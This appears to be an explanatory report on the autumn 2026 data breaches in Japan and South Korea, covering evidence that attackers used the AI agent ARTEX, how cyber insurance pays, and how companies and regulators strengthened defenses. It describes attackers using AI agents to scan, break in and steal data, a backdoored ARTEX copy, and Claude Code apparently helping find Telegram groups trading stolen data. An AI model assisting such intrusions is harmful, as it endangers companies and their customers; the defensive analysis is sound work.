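# Corporate defense and cyber insurance after the 2026 AI-linked attacks on Japan and South Korea

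## The attacks and the basics of cyber insurance

From late September 2026, attackers broke into the computer systems of banks, brokerages, telecoms, retailers and other organizations in South Korea and Japan, and in many cases took customer data. Security firms found that some of the attackers had used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed AI agent. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. ARTEX is designed for penetration testing, a mock attack that a company orders on its own systems to find security gaps before criminals do. Attackers can use the same software to find gaps in systems they have no permission to test.

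An attack is AI-linked when investigators or security firms report that the attackers used AI tools. Some of those reports are based on files from the attackers' servers, and others on little more than suspicion. For many of the autumn's breaches, nobody has publicly established whether the attackers used AI.

A breached company has to pay for investigators, lawyers, letters to customers and compensation, and it also loses business. Cyber insurance covers part of the company's own losses from a cyber incident and part of its liability to others. The insurer usually passes some of its share on to other insurers. How much the company still has to pay depends largely on a few numbers in the contract.

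### From late September to November 2026

The South Korean banks were hit first. Attackers stole data from several financial firms there between late September and early October, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the thefts affected 25,000 people at Shinhan Bank and 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank. KB Kookmin Bank put its own figure at 119, according to *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools and a China suspect* (Stanciuc, 2026). At one bank the attacker got in through a service that loan brokers use to check on applications, and at another through a mobile system that supports employees' work, neither of which holds deposits.

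On October 6, South Korean police opened a formal investigation into attacks on seven financial firms, including Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana Bank. The same day, the Financial Services Commission, the financial regulator, warned the hacked firms' customers to watch for phishing messages and loan scams. President Lee Jae Myung told a cabinet meeting that signs of possible AI use had emerged in some of the cases.

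One police case covered seven firms, but other counts soon exceeded that. Reuters reported at least nine banks by October 8. The figure was still nine on October 9, when two mega-churches were also looking into attacks that may have involved AI, according to a Reuters story reprinted in Claims Journal as *South Korea, Japan Buffeted By Hacks As AI Lowers Bar For Cybercriminals* (2026). By October 14 the total had reached 16 financial firms. Part of that increase may come from the broader category, since financial firms include more than banks. A second wave of attacks hit South Korea in late October, so none of the mid-October counts is final.

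Japan's victims came from a wider range of industries. The brokerage Daiwa Securities, the telecom company SoftBank Corp and the convenience store chain Lawson had all suffered incidents by the second week of October. On October 8 the digital transformation minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, called ministries and agencies together, and JPCERT/CC, which coordinates the response to computer security incidents in Japan, issued an alert about the break-ins. On October 9 the National Cybersecurity Office issued instructions for ministries to pass on to local bodies and companies. Judging by Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan warns for increased vigilance against rising cyberattacks*, much of the advice was basic, such as keeping security protection up to date, using strong passwords and watching the supply chain. By November 6, when the government announced an emergency package, attackers had reached dozens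 of companies and government agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026).

News reports on the overall number of incidents in Japan cite TrendAI, Trend Micro's enterprise security business. TrendAI recorded 86 cybersecurity incidents in September, about 18% more than in August and 37% more than in July, Claims Journal reported. The total for the first nine months of 2026 had already passed that for all of 2025. The percentages imply roughly 73 incidents in August and 63 in July, so incidents grew by about 16% from July to August, nearly as fast as in September. The rise was therefore under way well before the South Korean bank campaign began. TrendAI counts all incidents, not only AI-linked ones, so its figure is not enough by itself to establish that AI drove the increase.

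Cyber incidents were also rising in South Korea before the attacks. The government counted 1,236 in the first half of 2026, up 20% from a year earlier. Reports of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, rose 76.8%. But server hacking, the category closest to the autumn's bank breaches, fell.

### The evidence for AI use

The South Korean evidence comes mainly from *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, which the American security firm CrowdStrike published on October 7, 2026. CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a single internet address, where a server was running ARTEX. The attacker had left publicly accessible folders on that server and a second one. The folders contained ARTEX settings and histories of the attacker's sessions with AI models. Investigators often have to infer AI use from the speed or pattern of an attack,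 but here they could read the attacker's requests.

Coker writes that the attacker used ARTEX mainly to find vulnerabilities and break into particular services. ARTEX ran on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker used Claude Code, a coding agent from the American company Anthropic, for other tasks and asked it, for example, to help find groups on the messaging app Telegram that trade in Korean data. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money.

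The attacker's identity is much less certain. In one chat the user asked Claude to write a CV for a 26-year-old living in China's Guangdong province, and much of the press coverage repeated that detail. But the age did not match a date of birth given earlier in the chat, and CrowdStrike says it cannot firmly link the details to the attacker. Reuters called a telephone number from the report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter. As of October 8 nobody had named or charged a suspect, according to Stanciuc. The attacker may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong, but the CV could have been for a friend or the details could have been planted.

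The attacker's skill matters more to companies and insurers than the suspect's age does. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker would probably not have managed the campaign without AI, and Adam Meyers, who heads its work on adversaries, called the person's capabilities effective but not terribly sophisticated. According to ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), ARTEX automates hacking even for people with minimal computer skills. If that is right, more people can now attack a bank. The chat logs record what the attacker asked the AI to do, so they are only indirect evidence of what the same person could have done without it, and CrowdStrike's conclusion on that point remains a judgment.

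The main source on the attacks in Japan is *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026), an October 19 blog post by GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ (GMO), the security subsidiary of the Japanese internet group GMO. The post confirms that many of the recent break-ins came from AI. Five days earlier, GMO had judged AI use likely from traces in forensic logs. It then examined infrastructure behind the attacks and found that the attackers had used ARTEX. They had targeted about 20 companies, almost all Japanese, including nine in the same line of business. GMO also found six more servers from which attackers were using AI against Japanese companies. The targeted industries differed by server, with digital gifts and retail targeted from one, for example, and insurance and finance from another. Eight of the targeted companies had already announced data leaks in September or October.

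Appearing on a target list does not prove a breach. The overlap of eight makes a connection likely, but GMO does not trace any leak to a particular server in its post, and it limits its findings to what it can observe. The title is also broader than the evidence. Seven servers and eight leaks are a substantial part of the Japanese wave, but there were dozens of victims by early November.

Four days after GMO, TrendAI's researchers described three sets of attack servers that they had analyzed. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), whose title means "not only ARTEX", sorts them by how much the AI did. In one case an agent system handled the whole attack, in another AI assisted people who led the planning and toolmaking, and in the third AI had left traces only in the making of some tools. One operation linked 44 AI agents to automate everything from reconnaissance to data theft, according to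 TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026), which also reports that the attackers probed at least 19 organizations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. TrendAI's researchers stress that attackers still got in through faulty settings and old systems exposed to the internet.

JPCERT/CC, which does not sell security products, has also reported the use of AI tools. On October 23 it added a fifth type of attack to its alert, attempts that misuse AI penetration-testing tools such as Cairn, as 春夏冬 reported in *JPCERT/CC、AI侵入試験ツールを悪用した攻撃を追加 相次ぐ不正アクセスの注意喚起* (2026). These attempts may not have succeeded, but together with TrendAI's cases they make it hard to attribute the AI-linked attacks to one program.

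Early on, ARTEX's developer stopped updating the tool and closed its source code, citing misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026). Copies were already in circulation, however, and the FBI warned that altered versions and a paid edition remain in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way in.

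### The dispute over who attacked, and with what

As of mid-October, authorities were still investigating whether and how attackers had used AI in many of the breaches. TrendAI attributes many of the Japanese attacks to Russian-speaking ransomware groups such as LockBit and Qilin, which were both active long before ARTEX became known. Cisco Talos' *An overview of ransomware threats in Japan in 2025* lists 134 reported ransomware incidents in Japan that year, up 17.5% on 2024, and attributes 22 of them (16.4%) to Qilin. Japan's ransomware problem was therefore already growing, which is consistent with TrendAI's view, but figures for 2025 cannot establish who carried out the attacks in autumn 2026.

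The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. GMO studied a handful of servers and the companies on their target lists, while TrendAI's attribution concerns Japanese attacks more broadly. A Russian-speaking gang can also use AI. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said in September that one can now assume every attacker uses AI in some capacity. If he is right, AI use alone no longer distinguishes one attack from another, and the important question is how much of the work the AI did. Outsiders can rarely tell unless the attackers are careless with their servers.

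The number of attackers is less certain. GMO attributes the eight leaks it describes to a single group, and infers that the companies in Japan faced the same methods as the banks in South Korea. The servers do resemble one another in keeping almost entirely to Japanese companies and dividing them by industry. But the shared use of ARTEX is weak evidence of a single group, because it was open-source software that anybody could download. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on October 29, reports that a different actor had used it. An espionage group and a thief looking for buyers on Telegram had therefore started using the same program within weeks of each other. Altered copies have circulated since then, so finding ARTEX on a server is now even weaker evidence of who put it there.

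CrowdStrike, GMO and Trend Micro all sell security services and can profit from alarm. GMO's post ends with an invitation to order a security test. This is a reason to discount the broadest claims, such as GMO's title or CrowdStrike's view of what the attacker could not have done alone. It is a weaker reason to doubt that ARTEX was on the servers. Three companies with no evident reason to support one another treat that finding as consistent with what they have seen, and GMO passed it to law enforcement. TrendAI's point about old systems is the least dramatic of these claims and probably the most useful, since a company can fix an exposed server without knowing who is attacking it.

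Attribution can also affect whether insurance pays. Most cyber policies cover unauthorized access by either a person or an AI agent, but many exclude war and some attacks by states. A company may therefore be covered for damage caused by a thief but not for the same damage caused by a government's spies.

### How a cyber policy pays

In October Karen Wu, an analyst at the rating agency Fitch, wrote that the South Korean breaches had not yet caused material financial losses, but expected regulatory penalties, compensation for customers and higher security spending across the sector. Insurance treats these costs differently. Compensation is a standard part of cyber cover. Whether penalties are covered depends on the policy wording and on whether local law allows them to be insured. Security improvements after an attack, like those Japanese and South Korean companies have since taken on, are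 normally the company's own expense, because insurance pays only to restore what a company had.

Cyber insurance has two parts. The first covers the company's own losses: specialists to investigate what happened, restoration of systems and data, notices to customers, a call center, and income lost while systems are down. The second covers liability to others, which includes compensation the company owes to people or businesses harmed by the breach and the cost of defending against their claims. A policy may include both parts or only one. A company with only liability cover is not insured for the income it loses if its shops close for a week.

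Before selling a policy, an insurer decides whether to cover the company, what price (the premium) to charge and what terms to set. This is called underwriting. Two of the terms largely determine how much the insurer pays after a breach. The deductible is the part of each loss that the company pays first, and the payout limit is the most the insurer will pay. Many policies also set lower limits for particular costs, and they often cover only income lost after a waiting period of some hours.

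Take an invented company with a deductible of ¥10 million and a payout limit of ¥100 million. A breach costs it ¥250 million, all of a kind that the policy covers. The insurer takes off the deductible, which leaves ¥240 million, and pays that amount or the limit, whichever is smaller:

payment = min(¥100 million, ¥250 million − ¥10 million) = ¥100 million

The company pays the other ¥150 million, which is the ¥10 million deductible plus the ¥140 million above the policy limit. The same policy would divide other losses very differently.

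| Covered loss | Insurer pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|
| ¥8 million | nothing | ¥8 million |
| ¥60 million | ¥50 million | ¥10 million |
| ¥110 million | ¥100 million | ¥10 million |
| ¥250 million | ¥100 million | ¥150 million |

Up to ¥110 million the company's share never exceeds the deductible. Beyond that point every further yen is the company's own. For a large breach, then, the limit matters far more than the deductible: halving the deductible here would save the company nothing at all on the ¥250 million loss, because the insurer is already paying the maximum. (Some policies count the deductible as part of the limit. The insurer would then pay ¥90 million and the company ¥160 million.)

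Before the insurer pays for a breach, the company must send it a claim notification, a report of an incident that may lead to a payout. Policies usually require this promptly, and many require the insurer's consent before the company hires outside investigators or lawyers, so a company that delays notification can lose cover for money it has already spent. The insurer then investigates whether the incident falls within the policy period, whether an exclusion applies, whether the company described its security truthfully when it applied for the policy, and which bills count as covered loss.

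Insurers often pay a claim in installments. The forensic bill may arrive within weeks, while a liability claim can take years to resolve in court or by settlement. Insurers pay nothing on some notifications because the loss turns out to be smaller than the deductible or falls outside the cover. A jump in notifications, like the one at Japan's insurers in October, is therefore an early sign that insurers will face costs, but it does not reliably show how large those costs will be.

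Insurers pass on part of their risk by buying their own insurance, called reinsurance. An insurer's direct premium is the premium it collects from policyholders before paying for any reinsurance. In one common arrangement, the reinsurer receives a fixed share of premiums and pays the same share of claims. With a 40% share, the insurer in the example would recover ¥40 million of its ¥100 million payment and bear the other ¥60 million. The breached company would still bear ¥150 million, because its contract is only with the insurer.

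Another arrangement covers the insurer's combined claims from one event, with its own deductible and limit. Suppose one attack leads to payments of ¥100 million on each of 30 policies, or ¥3 billion in all, and the reinsurer has agreed to pay up to ¥1.5 billion once the total passes ¥1 billion. The insurer pays the first ¥1 billion, and also the ¥500 million left after the reinsurer reaches its limit. Insurers call this build-up of exposure to a single event accumulation. It worries them more in cyber insurance than in, say, fire insurance, because companies in different cities and industries run the same software. A flaw such as PHP2Shell, a pair of critical holes in the web programming language PHP with a patch dated October 21, can expose many of them at once.

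## How Japanese companies strengthened their defenses

In October 2026 the Japanese companies under attack mostly switched off exposed services, installed updates and warned customers about scams. Slower changes, such as tighter control of suppliers, were still largely at the planning stage at the end of the month. Companies disclosed a good deal about what had leaked but much less about what they had changed, which is partly sensible because describing new defenses also helps future attackers.

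### What the companies did

Daiwa Securities may have lost customer data even though it found no break-in to its own systems. An outside company, Scala Communications, managed its online customer inquiries. An intruder had access to Scala's server from about 8:33 p.m. on October 2 until 8:01 the next morning, and Daiwa learned of it later that day. On October 5, Daiwa announced that about 220,000 records might have leaked, according to 梅林's *大和証券、22万件情報漏えいか 顧客約11万人の口座番号も* (2026). The records included the names, email addresses and account numbers of about 110,000 customers.

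Daiwa told customers that nobody could get into an account or place a trade with this data alone. It contacted the people concerned and warned its other customers about calls and emails from impostors who might know what customers had asked. Scala had already taken unspecified emergency measures. Daiwa was checking its suppliers but planned to see Scala's findings and fixes before deciding how and when to tighten supplier controls.

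Ransomware struck IDC Frontier, a SoftBank subsidiary that rents out cloud servers, at about 3:40 a.m. on October 7 and took down services for 495 companies and local governments. The frozen-food distributor Nissui had to stop shipments to 1,200 business partners, according to Sim and Teo's *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (2026). IDC Frontier shut down the affected zones and cut them off from the network to prevent further damage.

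On October 8 IDC Frontier told clients it feared that it could not recover their data. By October 14 it had found the backups intact, according to 阿利恩's *日本軟銀旗下IDC Frontier雲端遭勒索軟體攻擊 495家企業與地方政府受波及* (2026). But only the 194 clients that had used the snapshot feature, which saves a copy of a server at a given moment, could recover their data from these backups. The other 301 needed backups of their own. The intruder had viewed the registration data of 48 clients, but IDC Frontier found no sign that anyone had viewed or taken data from clients' servers.

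On October 27 IDC Frontier traced the attack to a flaw in open-source software, reported no data leak and said that services would return in stages, according to INTERNET Watch's *「IDCFクラウド」が不正アクセスの調査結果公開、データ流出は「ありませんでした」* (2026). Two days after the attack, the railway companies JR East and JR Kyushu had warned that attackers might have compromised data on about 6.09 million and 1.3 million accounts, respectively. The warnings were reasonable at that stage, but they were false alarms if IDC Frontier is right.

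GMO Internet was also a victim, although its group includes the security firm that traced several of the attack servers. Attackers hit its foreign-exchange trading service and demanded a ransom. The company refused, said it would work with the police, and promised customers ¥5,000 and six months of free service, according to *Japan companies compensate users as cyberattacks buffet economy* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026) reports that in late October hackers claimed to have published a large set of sensitive customer data from GMO. Lawson reported a data leak in the same weeks, according to 阿利恩.

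Mizuho, by contrast, acted as a precaution. PHP's developers released the patch for PHP2Shell at 11 p.m. Japanese time on October 21, according to News On Japan's *PHP Security Flaw Forces Shutdowns Across Japan, Including Takaichi's Website*. The next day Mizuho and MUFG, two of Japan's largest banks, announced temporary maintenance, and Daiwa suspended some services, as 钱 (2026) reported in *PHP重大漏洞致日本多网站暂停服务*. Of Japan's 95 regional banks, 85 suspended some services, according to 髙岡's *【PHP騒動】地銀95行中85行が｢一部サービス停止｣…最悪の｢決済麻痺｣を回避した銀行業界に突きつけられた重い課題* (2026). The Japanese Bankers Association saw no effect on settlement between banks. Customers temporarily lost some online services, which the banks accepted to avoid leaving vulnerable servers open during the update.

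### Where each measure interrupts an attack

Attackers usually begin by scanning for systems reachable from the internet. A company can interrupt this by finding those systems first and closing the ones it does not need. Takayuki Sugiura, who heads the Japan Hackers Association, warned at a security conference that attackers target companies' VPNs, which provide remote access to their networks, because outsiders can see them, INTERNET Watch reported. Taking whole websites offline on October 22 was a drastic version of the same defense, and it protected the sites only while they were down. A list of exposed systems is useful for longer, but it omits systems the company has forgotten. Kim Seung-joo of Korea University told Sim and Teo that AI makes such neglected systems easier for attackers to find.

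Patching removes the flaw, but it can come too late. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws in the ten hours before the public announcement, and millions afterwards, according to Baptista, Sterling and Katsumura's *Millions of Hacking Attempts as Companies, Governments Rush to Patch PHP Flaws* (2026). A company that updated at once could therefore already have had an intruder, which a patch does not remove, so it also has to search its logs for signs of one. PHP is also part of many products that companies buy, and IPA, a government-backed computer security agency, advised organizations to check with the makers of those products in *PHPの脆弱性対策について* (IPA, 2026).

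Sugiura thinks companies now have no choice but to automate patching. Automation could save hours or days, but it also means installing updates that nobody has tested on the company's own systems, and a faulty update can bring down a bank's service just as an attack can. Closing for maintenance gives staff time to update and test, which may be why so many banks did it.

Identity checks matter at the next step, when an attacker tries to log in. The intruder at Scala logged in improperly and then appears to have used a malicious program to collect data, according to テレ朝NEWS's *企業向け問い合わせ受付システムに不正アクセス 最大5社から71万件余の情報漏洩か* (2026). Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough. It might have stopped this intruder, depending on how they obtained the login. It offers little protection against a flaw like PHP2Shell, because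 an attacker who can run code on a server remotely may never need to log in. Daiwa's assurance that nobody could trade with the leaked data also depends on how it checks customers' identities.

Supplier controls are harder, because the weak point belongs to somebody else. Scala kept several clients' data on the same server, and the one break-in may have exposed 713,126 records from up to five companies, including the watchmaker Citizen. New cases kept appearing through October:

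- On October 15 the brokerage Naito Securities disclosed a break-in to its online trading system that may have exposed data on up to 631 people, according to 三村's *内藤証券のネット取引システムに不正アクセス、最大631名の個人情報漏えいの可能性* (2026). Daiwa Institute of Research ran the system, so a company from Daiwa's own group was now the supplier.
- On October 23 Nomura Securities disclosed a possible leak of customers' email addresses through the company that sends its emails for one service, according to 三村's *野村證券「i-Port」で顧客メールアドレスなど漏えいの可能性、委託先 ユミルリンクへの不正アクセスが波及* (2026).
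- A break-in at the supplier Arcadia affected nearly 800 organizations, including at least 111 municipalities that use its disaster alert system, according to Sim and Teo.

Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at Nomura Research Institute, told Sim and Teo that companies should identify the outsourced services whose failure would stop the whole business, and strictly limit what outside partners can access. Access limits help when an attacker uses a supplier's login to enter the client's network, but they would not have helped Daiwa, because its data was on Scala's server. A client whose data is on a supplier's server can send less data, insist on storage separate from other clients', or have old records deleted. It can also ask for an outside assessment of suppliers it cannot inspect itself. In late October, IPA published guides to a security rating scheme that allows both self-assessment and third-party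 assessment, INTERNET Watch reported.

Monitoring software is meant to catch attackers who have already got in. It looks for unusual activity, such as a late-night login followed by a large download, and alerts staff or blocks the account. Alerts are of little use if nobody acts on them until morning. The intruder had access to Scala's server for about eleven and a half hours, almost entirely overnight, and the ransomware at IDC Frontier struck before dawn. Choi Kyoungjin of Gachon University near Seoul thinks AI tools also make suspicious behavior harder for defenders to spot, Claims Journal reported. If so, software trained on past attacks will miss more new ones.

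The last group of measures limits how much an intruder can copy or destroy. A company can keep its systems in separate sections, encrypt stored data and delete what it no longer needs. Deletion costs the least and is probably the most neglected. Scala's server, for instance, held a history of customers' past questions, and deleting them would have left less for an intruder to copy. The software company Sourcenext had 22.51 million customer records exposed, according to Sim and Teo.

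Backups help a company recover destroyed data, but they don't prevent theft. At IDC Frontier, 39% of clients could recover their data because they had switched on snapshots before the attack, the clearest case from October of an ordinary precaution reducing the damage. The attackers claim to have deleted more than 550,000 snapshots. If that unconfirmed claim is true, this precaution nearly failed too. A backup is safe from ransomware only if an intruder who controls the main system cannot delete it.

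### Which official measures bind companies

Few of the government's steps in October directly required companies to act. Furukawa's meeting on October 8 was for ministries and agencies, and the National Cybersecurity Office's instructions were only advisory for companies. In its PHP alert, IPA only asked organizations to consider taking countermeasures.

The Financial Services Agency, which supervises banks and brokers, has more leverage. According to 阿利恩, it was among the bodies that issued warnings, and it called for checks on third parties and on how firms verify identity online. The warning is not binding, but the agency inspects these firms and can order them to improve their operations. A bank therefore takes a greater risk by ignoring it than a restaurant chain, which the agency does not supervise.

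Companies' firmest duty predated the attacks. Japan's law on personal information requires a company to report a leak caused by an attack to the data protection authority and, in most cases, to tell the people whose data leaked. This helps explain the many detailed notices in October. The law does not specify which defenses a company must install. Japan and South Korea have both passed newer laws in response to breaches, but Sim and Teo think these look inadequate against attackers who use AI, work from abroad and target companies.

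Political pressure grew through October. On October 9 Masaaki Taira, who leads the ruling party's work on cybersecurity, spoke of a "national cyberspace emergency". After the Arcadia break-in, the internal affairs minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told local governments to arrange more than one way of sending disaster alerts. Reuters' *Japan to simulate cyberattacks as PHP flaws roil global internet* (2026) reported on October 23 that the country would run simulated attacks. A week later, Anderson and colleagues wrote that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was speeding up plans to bring Japan's cybersecurity up to the level of its peers. The emergency package followed on November 6. A plan like this can influence companies through funding or persuasion, but it binds them only once a law or a regulator's order puts it into effect.

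### Would ordinary security have been enough?

Nobuo Miwa, president of the Tokyo security firm S&J, thinks the attackers have had a breakthrough that makes many old assumptions about defense obsolete. "Our defenses need their own breakthrough as well," he told Reuters in a story reprinted in Claims Journal. He compared the attacks to carpet bombing, pointing out that AI does not get tired. He also said AI had largely removed the language barrier that used to hinder foreign hackers.

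There is much evidence that attackers still relied on familiar weaknesses. Paganini (2026), in *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI*, agrees with TrendAI that old systems and weak security remain key factors. Anderson and colleagues cite experts who blame Japan's outdated infrastructure. A review of 12 Japanese incidents from 2025 in ITmedia's *システムが止まった その1週間、情シスは何をしていたのか？* found similar causes, mainly neglected flaws, poor management of overseas sites and a lack of multi-factor authentication.

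This evidence is incomplete, however, because reviews of breaches look only at companies that attackers got into, and such companies will often turn out to have had weak security. Judging whether ordinary security was enough also requires knowing how many well-protected companies withstood the same attacks, and nobody seems to have published that number. The 2025 cases also predate the autumn's tools, so they cannot show that the same defenses would stop attacks using those tools.

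PHP2Shell is the strongest support for Miwa's argument. Baptista and colleagues report that researchers used AI to find flaws that had been in PHP for years, details became public before the fix was ready, and attacks followed. Until that evening, a company could have installed every available update and still been vulnerable. The IDC Frontier outage might support or contradict Miwa's argument, depending on whether a patch for the flaw existed before October 7. If it did, prompt updating would probably have prevented the outage.

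Even with PHP2Shell, the remedy was an old one: install the patch, or switch the service off until someone can. What seems to have become obsolete is the assumption that a company has weeks to patch, or that attackers will not notice a forgotten server or bother with a company whose documents are all in Japanese. The case for patching, multi-factor authentication and separate backups is if anything stronger than before. Miwa is probably right that defenders have to work much faster, but the October cases do not establish that they need a new kind of defense. (Miwa's company, like TrendAI, sells security.)

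### Costs and results

None of the five companies appears to have published what it spent on stronger defenses. The amounts that became public were for compensation, such as GMO's ¥5,000 per customer and the ¥3,000 that the parking and car-sharing company Park24 paid to users after a breach.

There is also no good evidence yet that any measure taken in October reduced the number of breaches. The public bodies that closed their websites on October 22 had found no unauthorized access or leaks, according to 钱, but this was less than a day after the patch, and nobody compared them with similar bodies that stayed online. On October 28 the government disclosed a breach of an official website about electricity and gas trading.

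The number of recorded security incidents in Japan was still rising. The Straits Times reported that TrendAI had recorded 723 in 2026 by October 20, or about 2.5 a day. Trend Micro's *2025年の国内セキュリティインシデントを振り返る* (2025) counted 559 in all of 2025, or about 1.5 a day. Trend Micro bases its 2025 figure on victims' own announcements and has started to include organizations whose data leaked through a third party. If the 2026 count follows the same rules, one break-in at a supplier like Scala can add several incidents, and part of the rise may come from more victims going public.

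The closest thing to a success is older and involves a different crime, in which intruders get into customers' online brokerage accounts and trade with their money. The Financial Services Agency publishes monthly figures on these intrusions. The table shows selected months from 金融庁's *インターネット取引サービスへの不正アクセス・不正取引の発生状況* (2026).

| Month | Account break-ins | Break-ins that led to trades | Value of unauthorized sales |
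|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 5,484 | 3,027 | ¥162.5 billion |
| July 2025 | 1,098 | 929 | ¥25.5 billion |
| October 2025 | 776 | 375 | ¥11.1 billion |
| January 2026 | 329 | 146 | ¥4.9 billion |
| April 2026 | 330 | 101 | ¥7.4 billion |
| June 2026 | 160 | 102 | ¥0.7 billion |

Break-ins to customers' accounts fell by 97% between April 2025 and June 2026. The share of break-ins that led to trades ranged from about 30% to 85% with no clear trend, and was higher in June 2026 (64%) than in April 2025 (55%). The improvement therefore came from fewer intruders getting into accounts, rather than from brokers stopping them once they were in. Better identity checks could explain this, as could criminals moving on to easier targets, and the agency's figures don't show how much each contributed. The figures also end in June, before the autumn attacks, and don't cover company servers. A broker with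 excellent login checks could still lose customers' names and account numbers through a supplier, as Daiwa may have done.

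## How South Korean financial firms strengthened their defenses

South Korea's regulators gave financial firms a security checklist and a deadline within days of the first bank breaches, while most of Japan's official steps in October were advisory. But the South Korean firms assessed themselves, and reports of new breaches continued after the deadline. By mid-November the Financial Services Commission, which sets the sector's rules, was drafting binding requirements for the kinds of systems that earlier tests had often omitted.

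### The 12-point self-assessment

The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which inspects financial firms, warned about AI hacking three weeks before the first breach was confirmed. On September 9 it summoned security chiefs from across the sector and asked for stronger defenses, according to Financial News' *Prepare for AI Hacking Threats* (2026).

On October 4 the commission's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, held an emergency meeting with the industry. The commission told firms to block all outside access that their work did not require. It also said it would hold strictly responsible any firm that fell victim to an attack whose details the authorities had already shared, as 박진혁 reported in *금융위, 연쇄 해킹사태에 전금융권 소집* (2026).

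The checklist had 12 items. The FSS and the Financial Security Institute, a specialist security body for the sector, asked firms to complete it and fix any gaps by October 8. *업무망 전수점검⋯은행권 인증·접근통제 '수술'* (이도훈, 2026) describes several of the items:

- **Exposure:** weaknesses in systems and services that outsiders can reach over the internet.
- **Access:** whether those systems properly check who a user is and what that user may do.
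- **Detection:** whether the firm had blocked the attackers' known internet addresses, looked for attempted or successful break-ins, and set up real-time monitoring.

The gaps that firms later reported suggest that the list also covered missing patches and systems that their makers no longer support.

Blocking known addresses is probably the weakest of these measures. The FSS had shared 28 distinct addresses by October 6, but an attacker can rent a new server in minutes. The addresses are more useful for searching old logs for break-ins that nobody noticed at the time. Firms were still searching their logs in mid-October, and the commission expected them to find more victims.

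Reuters reported that the commission had directed industry associations, regulators and affected executives to complete the assessment. Of the 555 firms in the results, 425 rated their security adequate and 130 (23%) reported gaps, according to 박's *16개사 10만건 정보 유출에 CEO 책임 강화 검토* (2026). Common problems included missing patches, a lack of real-time monitoring, and outward-facing systems that did not check users' identity or permissions. Small firms such as payment companies and online lending platforms reported relatively more gaps. Their security may well be weaker, but large banks also have more systems to overlook when reporting gaps.

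Nobody appears to have verified the 425 favorable answers before the commission published the totals on October 14. At a parliamentary audit five days later, the lawmaker Han Min-soo asked for them to be checked, arguing that self-inspection could not find every weakness. The FSS governor, Lee Chan-jin, replied that he had ordered a new survey of exposed systems, according to 임's *이찬진 "금융권 외부 노출 시스템 전수조사 다시 지시"* (2026).

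Han's doubt seems justified. Firms had only a few days, and they could not report old servers they did not know were online. The threat of strict responsibility may also have discouraged firms from admitting gaps, since regulators could use a record of the admission after a breach. The count of 130 firms that admitted gaps is therefore better treated as a minimum than as an estimate of the total.

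### What the banks changed

The banks' first measures, which 이도훈 collected on October 6, focused on the staff and loan-broker systems that attackers had used to get in.

| Bank | Source of the leak | What the bank said it was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Shinhan | System for loan brokers | Checking all services, blocking malicious addresses, and looking for further weak points with outside agencies and specialist firms |
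| KB Kookmin | Staff work system | Checking all systems, running a penetration test, and sharing its findings with the rest of the group |
| Hana | Sales support system | Closing the system to outside access, strengthening its login checks, and checking every service reachable from outside |
| BNK Busan | Web page for a mobile sales system used by staff | Closing the page to outside access and checking all its public web pages |

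KB Kookmin and Hana also increased monitoring for suspicious transactions, in case criminals used the stolen data against customers. Shinhan planned to watch Telegram and the dark web, which ordinary browsers cannot reach, for signs of further harm.

Closing a system works immediately, but staff or brokers lose a tool. A penetration test can find a weakness before an attacker does, but its results apply only to the bank's systems as they were on the day of the test. Hana's plan to strengthen its login checks may matter more in the long run, because it would let the bank reopen the system without restoring the old weakness.

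The heads of five major banks appeared at the October 19 audit and apologized or promised stronger security. Hana's chief executive, Lee Ho-seoung, said the bank would increase its security budget and staff and adopt AI-based security systems, according to *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). These promises, made to lawmakers two weeks after a breach, are weak evidence of what the banks will spend in later years.

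Two other banks at the same hearing, Woori and NH NongHyup, had also seen suspicious access attempts but had found no leak. Lee Chan-jin credited two basic defenses, multi-factor authentication at Woori and the small number of outside routes into NongHyup's systems. Woori said its authentication relies on designated tablets or smartphones, and NongHyup said it had no separate external system for loan brokers.

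NongHyup's explanation is more convincing because the bank had no loan-broker system for attackers to break into. It is unclear whether Woori's login checks stopped anyone, because how far the attackers got is not public. Two banks are a small sample, but the comparison includes banks that attackers tried and apparently failed to enter, which reviews of breached companies leave out. It suggests that fairly ordinary design choices helped, even against an attacker using ARTEX. Han wanted the FSS to test how well these measures worked and turn them into a standard for other firms, and Lee Chan-jin said he would look into it himself.

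### The second wave as a test

On October 17, nine days after the checklist deadline, the brokerage Daishin Securities detected suspicious access to a server that supports remote account openings. According to Lee and Lim's *Korea Financial Firms Hit By More Hacks as Asia Breaches Grow* (2026), an investigation found that data on 38,490 customers had leaked, including names, email and home addresses, and encrypted account and phone numbers. Mirae Asset Global Investments, which manages $461 billion, reported unauthorized access to some of its business web systems.

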